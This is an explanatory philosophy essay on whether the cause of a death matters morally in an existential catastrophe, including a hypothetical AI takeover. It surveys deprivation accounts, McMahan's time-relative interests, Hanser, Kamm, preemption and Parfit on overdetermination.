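# Does the cause of a person's death in an existential catastrophe matter morally?

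## What is being asked when we ask whether the cause of a death matters?

Several fields bear on whether the way a person dies matters morally. Philosophers of death ask why dying is bad for the person who dies, writers on the ethics of killing ask what a killer does wrong, and population ethicists ask whether a world with more happy people is better. Existential catastrophes, roughly events that would end humanity or ruin its future for good, bring these fields together because some of these catastrophes would kill everyone. It is not obvious whether each person's death in such a catastrophe would be worse than if they had died in a thunderstorm, or for whom it would be worse.

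One short answer comes from a thread on LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and the risks of AI. The thread discussed *Musk's non-missing mood* (2021), a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser about machine-learning researchers who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation within a few decades at 5%, 15% or even 40%, yet often do not seem upset about it. Someone asked whether death by AI is really more dire than the slow bodily decay that ends in cancer or Alzheimer's disease. A commenter answered that, to an individual human, death by AI is worse than death from old age only to the extent that it comes sooner and is perhaps more violent. A reply disputed even the violence, arguing that an AI might kill everyone very swiftly, which would leave timing as the only difference.

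The commenter added that to someone who cares about other people, the number of deaths is "pretty bad", and that to someone who cares about the species or about how many sentient beings there are, AI probably makes things a good deal worse. On this account, the answer depends on what an onlooker cares about. Moral philosophers also want to know which of these things an onlooker has reason to care about, and whether any of them makes a difference to the person who dies.

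### Mara's six deaths

Suppose that Mara, who is 40, dies at noon, painlessly and without warning. She would otherwise have lived another 40 good years. The six cases below differ only in the circumstances of her death, which helps to keep the possibilities apart.

| Case | What kills Mara | Who else dies | What comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lightning | A lightning strike | Nobody | Humanity carries on |
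| 2. Murder | A person who means to kill her | Nobody | Humanity carries on |
| 3. Asteroid | An asteroid impact | Everyone | No people and no successors |
| 4. War | A war between human beings | Everyone | No people and no successors |
| 5. Empty takeover | An AI | Everyone | Nothing of value |
| 6. Successor | An AI | Everyone | A worthwhile machine civilisation |

These stipulations remove both of the differences that the LessWrong commenter allowed. Mara dies no sooner in the takeover than in the thunderstorm, and it hurts no more. If the commenter is right, then, all six deaths are equally bad for her. (The word "violent" is slippery, though. A painless murder is still violent in the sense that somebody does it to her, and a defender of the comment would have to say whether that counts.)

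The table also shows which pairs of cases differ in only one respect. Lightning and Murder differ only in who or what does the killing, and so do Asteroid and War. Empty takeover and Successor differ only in what comes afterwards. No pair differs only in the number of deaths. Asteroid kills billions more people than Lightning, but it also ends the human future, so a reader who finds Asteroid worse cannot tell from that pair which difference is responsible. A disaster that killed billions of people but left enough survivors to rebuild would separate the two.

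Causes of death also differ in whether they involve intent, as murder does and lightning and asteroids do not. Many people help cause a war, but few of them may have meant to kill everyone, and none need have heard of Mara. AI is harder to classify because it is unclear whether an AI can wrong a person. If it can't, the people who built it may still have wronged her.

### Three questions about one death

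Someone who says that Murder is worse than Lightning could mean that Mara loses more. They could mean that the world is worse for having a murder in it. Or they could mean that the murderer does something terrible to her, which lightning cannot do. These are answers to different questions:

- How bad is the death for Mara?
- How bad is the outcome?
- How gravely does someone wrong her?

How bad Mara's death is for her depends on her own life. We compare the life she had with her comparison life, the one she would have had if she had not died at noon. On the most widely accepted theory, the deprivation account, her death is bad for her to the extent that it takes away a life that would have been good.

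An outcome includes everyone's gains and losses and, on some theories, losses that fall on nobody. Wronging Mara, by contrast, means violating a claim she has on how others treat her, so there must be someone on whom she has that claim.

Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher who works on the ethics of killing, argues for part of this distinction in *Death, Killing, and War*. He thinks the badness of death for the victim cannot adequately explain why killing is wrong, though he notes that most people assume the two are closely connected. He gives a case in which killing is wrong even though death is hardly bad for the victim. A permanently unconscious person will inevitably die within a day or two, and somebody kills him for one of his organs because killing him now is the only way to save the patient who needs it.

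The man loses next to nothing, since he would never have woken up. The recipient gains perhaps decades, so the outcome is better if we simply add up well-being. Yet in law this is murder. It is a marginal case, and McMahan concedes that our intuitions about killing may begin to break down when the victim has so little life left to lose, so the moral verdict is less firm than the legal one.

McMahan's more general argument relies on ordinary cases. Breaking both of a person's arms is worse than breaking a little finger, and stealing $5,000 is worse than stealing $5. In these cases, the act is more seriously wrong when the harm is greater. But it does not seem more seriously wrong to kill a 30-year-old than a 40-year-old, although the younger victim typically loses more. McMahan's explanation is that the killer fails to respect the worth of the person, which does not depend on how much good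 her remaining years would have held.

Karhu's *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong* rejects the thesis that the objection to killing a person is equally strong regardless of the victim's age, temperament or loss. If Karhu is right, killing someone can be a more serious wrong when the victim loses more by dying. The loss would still be distinct from the wrong, because a person killed by lightning suffers the loss without being wronged.

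The distinction also clears up the exchange on LessWrong. One objector replied to the commenter that "Senescence doesn't kill the world," which is true and bears on how bad the outcome is. The commenter's claim was about how bad the death is for the person who dies, so both can be correct.

### Existential catastrophe and extinction

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. In the cases that concern Mara, everyone dies, but an existential catastrophe is not the same as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) begins with the proposal that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it.

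Defining existential catastrophe as human extinction has two problems. First, extinction will come eventually whatever we do, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so at most premature extinction is catastrophic. Second, the definition gives too much weight to species membership. It would be no cause for concern in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species. From an impartial point of view, it need not even be a catastrophe if some other kind of being replaced us, provided that it had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Greaves therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

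Even the amended version is too narrow. A nuclear war might leave a small population permanently at subsistence level. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep nearly everyone in misery. Humanity doesn't go extinct in either scenario, but people who study existential risk worry about them just as much.

Most writers have dealt with this by defining existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Nick Bostrom's definition is similar. Greaves objects that "potential" must be defined carefully. Suppose a global dictatorship takes over and people have a 1% chance of ever overthrowing it. If potential means the best future that is still possible, humanity has lost none, because the same future is still possible, though now very unlikely.

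She prefers to work with expected value, which is the average of the values of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Her definition is that an existential catastrophe brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. In simplified notation, an event C qualifies if the loss is permanent and

V(now) − V(C) > α × [V(now) − V(X)]

Here V(now) is expected value as things stand, V(C) is what it would be if C happened, and V(X) is what it would be if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. The fraction α is vague, and Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. Suppose V(X) is 0, V(now) is 100, life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction, and an overthrow would restore all the lost value. The takeover then cuts expected value from 100 to 1, a 99% loss that passes either threshold.

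V(C) has to reflect what C would cause, not what C would be evidence for. If AI has secretly made the dictatorship permanent and people later find out, the discovery is terrible news, but on Greaves's preferred reading it is not a second catastrophe, because finding out changes nothing about the regime.

Mara's death has no special role in the formula. An existential catastrophe can happen without killing anyone, and Greaves remarks that when we count early extinction as one, we are thinking primarily of the whole lost future rather than the disvalue in the event itself, large as that is. So if we learn that Mara died in an existential catastrophe, we learn something about the value of what would have come later. It remains to be shown that this makes any difference to how bad her death is.

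Second, human extinction can also occur without existential catastrophe. Human beings die out in all four of the cases in which everyone dies, but in Successor a civilisation follows. Greaves allows that human extinction through an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe if large numbers of beings with high welfare exist afterwards. The AI itself need not be sentient, so long as it goes on to create such beings. On her broad reading of "humanity", Successor is therefore human extinction without existential catastrophe. Someone who takes "humanity" to mean human beings will classify it differently, but the label makes no difference to Mara.

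As Greaves acknowledges, a definition that uses extinction as its benchmark picks out terrible events only if premature extinction would itself be terrible, and some philosophers doubt that. Part of the disagreement is between what the philosopher Émile Torres calls the equivalence view and the further-loss view. On the first, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in how it comes about, while on the second, humanity's absence afterwards is an additional loss.

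### Whose losses count, and whether they add up

Much of that disagreement goes back to the person-affecting view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a more careful version, on which a choice makes one future worse than another only if it is worse for, or otherwise bad for, at least one person who does or will exist in that future. In Asteroid, Mara exists in that future and loses 40 years, so her death can count against it. The great-grandchildren she might have had never exist there, so their absence is not bad for them. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the same attitude when he wrote that we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people".

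On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. The standard example is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter whose. On the total view, Asteroid is worse than Lightning because other people die too, and worse still because all the good lives that would have followed are lost. Impersonal evaluation also counts Mara's loss of 40 years, which is bad for her and makes the world worse. But on McMahan's reading of the philosopher John Broome, some lives are worth living for the people who live them yet add nothing to the value of the world. Death would be bad for a person with such a life but would not make the outcome worse.

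The separateness of persons is a different idea, though it often turns up in the same arguments. McKerlie (1988) describes it in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*: different people live different lives, and each life consists of experiences that the other lives do not share. Hardly anyone denies this description. According to *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory*, much liberal philosophy is distinctive in claiming that it matters enormously for morality. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, since the later relief is also hers. John Rawls objected that utilitarians, who want to maximise the total good, apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person bears the burden and another gets the benefit. Robert Nozick agreed, and denied that there is any "social entity" that enjoys the overall gain. Rawls then moved towards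 equality and Nozick towards rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* sets out a utilitarian reply that doesn't require belief in a social entity. Utilitarians can say that it is rational to reduce suffering, whoever bears it, and that the painful operation is just the special case in which only one person is involved. The disagreement is then about whether the operation makes sense because it reduces suffering or because it reduces the patient's *own* suffering.

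In Asteroid, about eight billion people die, but each of them dies only once. This is the fact of separateness, and a utilitarian can accept it. Rawls and Nozick add a moral claim about trading one person's loss for other people's gains. Someone could accept that claim too and still think it is worse if everyone dies than if only Mara dies.

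## How bad is death for the person who dies?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) thought that death is not bad at all for the person who dies, so he would have said that none of Mara's six deaths was bad for Mara. He wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that "death is nothing to us", because good and bad require awareness and death ends all awareness. He added that we never meet our own deaths, because we no longer exist once death has come.

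The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) restates this as a puzzle about timing. A harm needs someone who suffers it, something it consists in, and a time when it happens. If Mara's death harms her after noon, she no longer exists, and it is hard to say what could harm her then. If it harms her before noon, she still exists, but her death has not happened yet.

Epicurus did not deny that dying can hurt or that people dread death. But he thought that if something does no harm when it arrives, we have no good reason to be distressed about it beforehand. On his view, a patient who lies awake in fear of death is suffering from a groundless fear.

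### Two modern defences of Epicurus

In *Death's Shadow Lightened*, Rubio (2021) accepts that people who die usually miss out on good things, but denies that missing out is a serious harm. Rubio compares it to an opportunity cost, which is whatever we give up by doing one thing rather than another. For example, if you spend the afternoon at a free exhibition, you give up going to a concert that afternoon.

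Rubio tests the view that death is bad only because of what it deprives people of, using several cases in which, by stipulation, the victims lose the same total amount of well-being. In one, an epidemic kills everyone in a village so remote that nobody elsewhere misses them. In another, a pension fund makes a bad bet and cuts its payments by one fifteenth. In a third, hackers take down a dating site for a day, and people who would have met happy partners never find anyone. In a fourth, a casino gets lucky, and a group of card sharps miss out on millions. Rubio expects us to save the villagers if we can prevent only one of these events. But if the view were right, we would have no more reason to prevent the epidemic than any of the others.

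The stipulation of equal totals matters because each pensioner loses very little, so it takes a huge number of pensioners to match the village. Someone who thinks that a few large losses are worse than many small ones would save the villagers without believing that death is special. The card sharps avoid that problem, but a small group of them could match a whole village only if each lost far more than a villager does, which is hard to imagine. Even if we accept Rubio's verdict, it is odd support for Epicurus's view. If death is worse than an equal deprivation of some other kind, perhaps it is bad in some further way. Rubio looks for a further harm that would be serious enough and does not find one.

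Sušnik (2020), in *Death as a fact of life*, defends Epicurus differently, by separating what is bad for a person from what is bad for that person's life. Suppose the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever, but also make him want nothing else. Sisyphus is doing well, since he spends all day doing what he most enjoys, but his life is still a poor one. Sušnik thinks that only changes to a person's body or mind can benefit or harm the person, whereas many kinds of facts can make a life better or worse. On this view, an early death can be bad for Mara's life without being bad for Mara.

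Sušnik thus concedes that Mara's death can be bad for her, if "bad for her" just means that her life goes worse than it would have gone. The remaining dispute is whether a worse life, without any change in the person who lives it, amounts to harm.

### Nagel's reply and the deprivation account

Most philosophers who reject Epicurus's argument follow Thomas Nagel. In his foreword to *Saving People from the Harm of Death*, McMahan credits Nagel's short 1970 article with restarting serious philosophical discussion of death after almost two thousand years.

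In *Death* (1970), Nagel agrees with Epicurus that being dead is not unpleasant. Shakespeare has been dead much longer than Proust, but we don't think he has suffered a greater evil. Nagel thinks death is bad only because it deprives us of the goods in life, such as perception, activity and thought. He doesn't count bare biological survival among these goods, since almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now and dying twenty years later without waking.

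Epicurus would say that a loss nobody feels is not bad for anybody. Nagel answers with the example of a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, though he never finds out and never suffers for it. Most of us still think this is a misfortune for him. Nagel suggests that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal is already bad.

His more elaborate example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. We don't pity a three-month-old in much the same state. We pity the man because of the person he was and could be now, even though it is doubtful whether that person still exists. So a misfortune can be the contrast between what happens to someone and what could have happened, and we needn't find a moment when it takes place. Mara's misfortune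 is that her life is over when she could have gone on living, even though nothing bad is happening inside her at one o'clock.

There must still be someone who suffers the loss. Beethoven had no children, and Nagel denies that this was a misfortune for the children he never had. Nagel makes a related point against Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, who argued that we should not mind the time after our deaths because we don't mind the time before our births. On Nagel's view, Mara would have been alive in the following years if she had not died at noon, but she could not have been alive long before her birth, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else.

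The deprivation account turns Nagel's contrast into a subtraction:

badness of a death for a person = value of the comparison life − value of the actual life

Suppose each good year is worth 1. Mara's comparison life lasts 80 years and her actual life lasts 40, so the badness of her death is 80 − 40 = 40. If a man dies at 80 and would otherwise have had 8 more good years, the badness of his death is 88 − 80 = 8. The years each person has already lived are part of both their actual and comparison lives, so they cancel out and only the lost future years count.

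Bad years reduce the value of the future a person loses by dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 more good years, worth 250, and then five years of mostly suffering, worth −50. Her death therefore deprives her of a net value of 200. If she would have spent all thirty years in agony, her death would have been good for her.

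In *The Severity of Death*, Johansson starts from the natural thought that dying at 80 may be bad, dying at 40 is worse, and dying at 20 is worse still. He takes age to be one factor in how bad a death is, though he thinks the full story is more complicated. In the formula, age matters only because younger people usually have more to lose. A 20-year-old whose illness leaves her only five good years loses less by dying today than the man of 80 with eight years left.

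People usually see Keats's death at 24 as tragic, but not Tolstoy's at 82. Nagel agreed that Keats lost more, but he thought it might still be terrible to die at 82, or even at 806. He thought the hardest problem for his view was how realistic a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, so perhaps dying at a normal age is not a misfortune for a human. Nagel was inclined to think it is, because people experience their own futures as open-ended.

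### McMahan's discount

The formula also implies that the worst possible death comes at the start of life. A newborn with 80 good years ahead loses 80, while a 20-year-old with 60 ahead loses 60. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, finds this hard to believe and argues that most people do too. He says that, by a conservative estimate, two in three human conceptions end in natural death before birth. Most people think that we begin to exist at conception, yet societies spend very little on preventing these deaths. Even if the causes are too varied for research to address easily, McMahan argues, a society that cared enough would at least try to prevent the most common ones.

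The question affects how researchers measure the harm that different diseases cause. According to McMahan, researchers on the long-running Global Burden of Disease Study at first weighted deaths by age but later dropped the weights. Under the new assumptions, a newborn's death is a substantially greater loss than a 20-year-old's, but the death of a fetus just before birth is no loss at all.

McMahan's alternative, the time-relative interest account, discounts the good that an individual loses by dying. The weaker the ties would have been between the individual at the time of death and the later self who would have enjoyed that good, the larger the discount. These ties include memory, lasting beliefs and character traits, plans for the future, and the physical and functional continuity of the brain. An infant doesn't know that it has a future and has no plans for it, and the adult it becomes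 will remember nothing of being an infant. So although they are the same individual, the infant has only a weak interest in the adult's life.

We can illustrate McMahan's idea by multiplying the lost good by a connection factor between 0 and 1. McMahan gives no numbers, so the factors below are invented. Each is an average, because a 20-year-old is more closely tied to herself at 21 than at 70.

| Who dies | Good years lost | Connection | Simple formula | With the discount |
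|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| Mara, 40 | 40 | 0.95 | 40 | 38 |
| Man of 80 | 8 | 0.95 | 8 | 7.6 |

The discount reverses the order of the newborn and the 20-year-old, as would any newborn factor below 0.675. The discount barely changes the result for Mara.

One objection is that evolution may have produced the intuition McMahan wants to save. Parents grieve most for adolescents, and the writer Robert Wright attributes this to the investment parents lose when a child dies just before it can reproduce. McMahan replies that we make similar judgments about other people's children, in whom we have invested nothing, and that an evolutionary explanation and a moral one can both be true.

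McMahan also answers an apparent counterexample to his account. Your closest friend will certainly die within hours, and you have a device that would cut most of his psychological ties to his own future. If weaker ties make a death less bad, using the device would seem to do him a favour. McMahan denies this, because being cut off from your own future is itself a misfortune. Suppose your friend would lose 40 good years and the device lowers his factor from 0.9 to 0.2. The badness of his death falls from 36 to 8, but the device itself does 28 units of harm. This reply is consistent with McMahan's view of infants, who never had such ties and so have not lost them.

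### Hanser's objection to comparing lives

McMahan keeps the comparison between two lives and adjusts the result. Hanser (2005), in *Where's the Harm in Dying?*, thinks the comparison is a mistake, partly because it implies that a death does almost no harm if something else would have killed the person soon afterwards. He also objects to McMahan's argument for comparing lives, which is that a person who no longer exists is not in a bad state, so death must be bad by comparison with the life it rules out. Hanser replies that losing one's life could be bad in its own right, whether or not it leads to a bad state or a worse life.

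Hanser compares death to blindness. On the deprivation account, losing your sight harms you only if your life would have gone better had you kept it. Hanser thinks it harms you even if blindness leads to a happier life, because sight is an important human good. Death is the loss of what he calls the vital powers, the basic capacities that all our others depend on. As long as those powers are still good for the people who have them, everyone who dies suffers roughly the same harm. Hanser separates harm from misfortune, so Mara's death may still be a greater misfortune than the 80-year-old's, since her prospects were better.

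This would help explain why killing a younger adult does not seem more seriously wrong than killing an older one. McMahan relies on respect alone, but Hanser can say that the harm is part of what makes both killings wrong, because both victims suffer about the same harm.

Hanser's account looks weaker when we have to choose whom to save. If one patient would live another ten years and another would live twenty, it seems we should save the one with twenty. Hanser agrees that the extra years are a reason to choose her, but says this is because she would receive the greater benefit, not because she would otherwise suffer the greater harm. That is consistent, but it still relies on comparing future years. His account does better with the case of a driver trapped in a burning car who begs for a painless death. On the deprivation account, shooting him is simply a benefit, whereas Hanser calls it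 a justified harm, which fits the reluctance many people would feel.

### Insult, terror and extinction

Frances Kamm, an American moral philosopher, thinks deprivation is only one of the things that make death bad. In *Morality, Mortality*, Kamm (1993) asks whether death is worse for us than our nonexistence before birth. Suppose, contrary to what Nagel thought, that a woman who dies at 70 could have come into existence ten years earlier. By starting late she loses ten good years, just as she would by dying ten years early. According to the formula, these losses are equally bad, but the early death seems worse.

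Part of Kamm's explanation is what she calls the insult factor. In a review of *Almost Over*, Kamm's later book about dying, Belshaw lists what it includes: death happens to a person, destroys her, takes away a life she already had, lowers her from a good state to a neutral one at best, and ends all hope of a good future. Starting to exist later does none of this, because there is nobody yet for it to happen to. The word "insult" is misleading when one of the cases is a murder. Kamm's insult does not come from a killer, so Mara suffers it as much if lightning kills her as if the murderer does.

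The extinction factor is the permanent end of one person, not of the human species. In *Almost Over*, Kamm calls the corresponding view Alloverism. Burri (2024), reviewing the book in *Mind*, describes it as the view that death is bad simply because it ends our existence and conscious experience. Kamm gives the example of a man who would rather be unconscious for a long time and then have his remaining good years than have them now. He gets the same number of good years either way, so deprivation can't explain his preference. Waiting appeals to him because it delays the point when it is all over for him.

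Kamm's terror factor is harder to separate from extinction. It is best read as the dread that a permanent end gives us reason to feel, not as fright at the sight of a weapon. Mara dies without warning and feels no terror in any of the six cases, but her end is just as permanent. If this reading is right, the terror factor contradicts Epicurus, who thought we have no reason to dread such an end.

Kamm has since added another view, Willhavehadism, which holds that a person's death is less bad the better the life she will have had by the time she dies. Suppose Tom dies at 20 and loses five years, while Filippa dies at 50 and loses twenty, and all their years are equally good. The simple formula makes Filippa's death four times as bad. Kamm thinks Tom's is worse, because he will have had so little, and that we should save him if we can save only one of them.

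According to Hanser, McMahan similarly holds that losing twenty years of life is a lesser misfortune at 60 than at 20, because the older person has already gained more from life.

Burri doubts that Tom's short life shows anything about how bad his death is, since we could just say that he had the worse life. The argument from saving people also depends on how much longer each person would live. If Tom would live only one more day and Filippa twenty more years, we should save Filippa, as the simple formula suggests. Burri concludes that Kamm's view can add to the deprivation account but cannot replace it. That seems right, and it also applies to insult and extinction. They explain why death is worse than a late start, but do little to explain why Mara's death is worse for her than the 80-year-old's is for him.

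### Where a cause of death can enter

The deprivation formula measures how bad a death is for someone by comparing the life she had with the life she would otherwise have had. The cause of death can affect the result only by changing one of those lives, most obviously by changing when she dies. If an AI kills Mara at 40 when she would otherwise have had a fatal heart attack at 50, she loses ten good years.

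How a person dies also affects how bad the death is for them. If Mara spent her last month in enough pain to cancel out a good year, her actual life would be worth 39 instead of 40, and the total loss would rise to 41. A painful accident can therefore be worse for her than a painless murder.

The cause of death also affects the comparison life, because we have to imagine what would have happened without that cause. In Lightning, we can imagine the same world without one bolt, but in War we have to imagine a world without the war, and Mara's life in that world depends on what kind of peace we imagine.

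Under McMahan's discount, a cause could also matter by weakening Mara's ties to her future before it killed her, as the device does in the case of the dying friend. A sudden death leaves no time for this. On Hanser's view, Mara loses her vital powers whatever destroys them. On Kamm's view, she loses a life she already had, and her existence ends for good, in all six cases. It may matter to Mara whether her work and her family outlive her, but that is a question about posthumous harm. Kamm's extinction factor concerns only the end of Mara herself.

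For Epicurus, only the dying and the fear before it can be bad for the person who dies. Both can vary greatly with the cause of death. If astronomers announced the asteroid a year in advance, billions of people would spend that year in dread, whereas nobody dreads a particular bolt of lightning. Epicurus would call the dread groundless, but people would still suffer from it.

In every case, Mara's death scores 0 on Epicurus's view, because she has neither pain nor warning. It scores 40 on the simple formula and 38 with the discount in the table. The last two scores depend on the assumption that she would otherwise have had 40 more good years. If lightning kills her an hour before an asteroid would have, her comparison life is only an hour longer than her actual one.

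## What if the person would soon have died of something else?

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause kills a person whom another cause would otherwise have killed soon after. In McMahan's example, a 20-year-old man absent-mindedly steps off the kerb and a bus kills him instantly. The autopsy reveals an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery of his brain, that would certainly have burst and killed him within a week. On the deprivation formula, the bus deprived him of that week, or about 0.02 of a good year. If his arteries had been healthy, he might have lost 40 years or more.

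This is hard to believe. McMahan imagines someone telling the man's mother to cheer up because her son had only a week left anyway. This would not console her, and it is not clear that it should.

Yet the formula seems to get something right. McMahan's 1988 article *Death and the Value of Life* describes two men who are hit by a bus. Schmoe is 30 and healthy. Joe is six months younger, but has a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. If you had known about the disease and could have pulled only one of them out of the way, it seems you should have pulled Schmoe, who had more to lose. A good revision of the formula would therefore have to explain both why the rescuer is right to choose Schmoe and why Joe's mother is right to find no comfort in the autopsy.

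### McMahan's attempts at a repair

McMahan's 1988 proposal starts from another case, in which a soldier named Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have shot the officer seconds later. Nobody thinks the officer lost only a few seconds of life. McMahan suggests that when we ask what would have happened if someone had not died, we should imagine away the whole chain of causes behind the death, not just the last link. Ivan's shot resulted from the battle, which resulted from the Crimean War. If we remove the war, Boris doesn't shoot the officer either, and the officer has a long life ahead of him. But if we remove the chain of causes that put Joe under the bus, he still has his disease.

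This gives plausible answers in both cases, but it makes a person's loss depend on how the two threats are connected. Suppose a missile kills Mara on Monday, and another missile from the same war would have hit her house on Tuesday. Without the war, she would have had 40 more good years. Now replace Tuesday's missile with an asteroid unrelated to the war. Her loss shrinks to a day, although she dies at the same moment and would have died at the same moment on Tuesday. By the time McMahan wrote about the young pedestrian, he no longer thought that a shared chain of causes could explain why the officer's death is tragic and the pedestrian's is hardly bad at all.

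The philosopher Fred Feldman offers a simpler answer. He says the tragedy for the officer is that he died young, not that he died at that moment or from Ivan's bullet, so we should compare his life with one in which he does not die young. McMahan replies that this changes the subject from how bad this particular death was to how bad it is to die at any time in one's youth. It is also arbitrary to stop at the end of youth, rather than at old age or the longest possible human life.

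McMahan then tries to do better with what he calls the Inheritance Strategy. If the pedestrian had died of the aneurysm a week later, he would have lost 40 years, because he would otherwise have lived until a heart attack at 60. Surely dying a week earlier can't be less bad, so the death under the bus must "inherit" the badness of the death from the aneurysm. But the same reasoning applies to the heart attack. Without it, the man would have lived until a stroke at 80, so his loss rises from 40 years to 60, and we can repeat the reasoning for the stroke.

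It is hard to decide how long a life to imagine for the person who died. If we imagine only a normal lifespan, then people who have already lived longer than that lose nothing by dying, even if they are energetic and full of plans. We could instead use the longest possible lifespan, but then we have to imagine people ageing until they reach it. In McMahan's example, a man dies at 60 when the limit is 140. Living to 140 would have given him 40 more good years, followed by 40 years of agony. If each good year is worth 1 and each year of agony −1.5, the total is 40 − 60 = −20, which absurdly implies that his death at 60 was good for him because it spared him years he would never have lived to see.

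McMahan gives up the strategy and accepts that the bus deprived the pedestrian of only a week of life. But he distinguishes this from the pedestrian's overall loss, which is all the good in prospect for him that he missed, whatever the combination of causes. That loss is at least 40 years, which he would have lived only if he had escaped both the bus and the aneurysm. His mother is grieving for the overall loss. What the autopsy revealed doesn't make that loss any smaller, but it does change what we should blame for it.

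This is the most successful of the repairs because it explains both reactions. The rescuer needs to know how much life a rescue would give Joe, which is two months. Joe's mother is thinking about the life he might have had. The drawback is that most of the loss is no longer due to the death itself.

### A missile on Monday and an asteroid on Tuesday

Suppose a missile kills Mara at noon on Monday and an unrelated asteroid kills everyone else at noon on Tuesday. What she lost depends on whether we compare her death with what would have happened without the missile, or without both the missile and the asteroid.

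| What we imagine away | When Mara dies | Extra life she gets |
|---|---|---|
| The missile | Tuesday | One good day |
| The asteroid | Monday | None |
| Both | At 80 | 40 good years |

The missile took one day from her, and that is the loss that matters to someone who could have stopped the missile but not the asteroid. The asteroid took nothing, because she was already dead. That leaves nearly 40 years that neither cause took from her on its own. On McMahan's account, she lost those years because the missile killed her and the asteroid would have killed her if the missile had not. He admits that it is puzzling how an actual loss can be due partly to something that would have happened but did not.

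It is also unclear whether Mara had 40 years to lose. Under McMahan's Realism Condition, a good counts towards someone's overall loss only if it was genuinely in prospect. If a space mission could have diverted the asteroid, Mara's position is like that of the pedestrian, whose aneurysm a surgeon could have repaired.

If nothing could have stopped the asteroid, Mara's position is closer to that of another of McMahan's characters, a child who dies at 12 of progeria, a disease that resembles very rapid ageing. McMahan supposes that nothing could have given the child more good life, so by the Realism Condition the child loses nothing by dying. He still thinks the child suffers a grave misfortune, that of running out of possibilities so early, after getting so little from life. We could say the same of Mara at 40. Her misfortune would be that she had no future left by Monday morning, and the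 missile would make it only slightly worse.

But the condition is vague, and McMahan is more generous elsewhere. He thinks it is tragic when a 20-year-old dies of a genetic disease that nobody could have cured, because finding a cure is the sort of thing that happens, whereas being rescued by friendly aliens is not. It is hard to say whether stopping an asteroid that nobody could in fact have stopped is more like finding a cure or being rescued by aliens.

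Hanser's *Where's the Harm in Dying?* avoids these puzzles. In one example, A kills B a few hours before hit men would have. Hanser thinks B suffers just as serious a harm as if the hit men had killed him, and that A caused it, because A actually killed him. On this view, the missile destroyed Mara's vital powers on Monday, and an asteroid on Tuesday cannot lessen that harm. This fits our sense that whoever fired the missile did something serious to her, though Hanser still has to count future years to explain why a rescuer should choose Schmoe over Joe.

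### Two causes at once

Now suppose that two countries, A and B, each fire a missile at Mara's city. Both missiles hit her house at noon, and either alone would have killed her. This is the strictest form of overdetermination, because she would still have died at noon if only one country had fired. For each missile, the comparison life is therefore as long as her actual life, so the loss is 40 − 40 = 0. Neither country seems to have harmed her, even though she has lost 40 years.

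In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither act, considered alone, harms the man. But he thinks the two people harm him *together*, because he would have lived if neither had shot. An act that harms nobody by itself can therefore be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In Mara's case, we compare her actual life with the life she would have had if neither country had fired. Her loss from the two attacks together is 80 − 40 = 40.

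Parfit counts only the smallest group of people such that, if all of them had acted differently, the victim would not have suffered the harm. Restricting it to the smallest group excludes bystanders. Mara would also have lived if A, B and an uninvolved stranger had all acted differently, but the stranger did not harm her.

He treats preemption the same way. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Y's act is not worse for the man, since it spares him the pain. X's act makes no difference to him either, because Y would have killed him anyway. But X and Y together harm him. McMahan says something similar about the pedestrian, whose overall loss also depends on two things having gone differently.

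Parfit's answer is attractive for a catastrophe like War. If two sides fire far more warheads than it takes to kill everyone, perhaps no single warhead makes a difference to Mara, but it would be perverse to conclude that nobody harmed her. However, Parfit's answer faces several difficulties.

Suppose A knows that B will fire whatever A does, so Mara will die at noon even if A holds back. Someone who judges each act only by the difference it makes can agree that A and B together did something terrible. But they can still ask what reason A had to hold back, since doing so would not have helped Mara. Parfit can reply that A should not take part in a harm that A and B do together. But perhaps A's act is wrong simply because it kills Mara or shows no respect for her, in which case we don't need joint harm to explain why it is wrong.

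The rule about the smallest group also has a problem when there are several smallest groups. Imagine that Mara is in a shelter that two missiles can destroy but one cannot, and that A, B and C each fire one. She would still have died if just one of them had held back, but not if any two had. So there are three smallest groups: A and B, A and C, and B and C. We could count everybody who belongs to at least one of these groups, which gives the natural verdict that all three people harmed her, but this is an addition to Parfit's rule.

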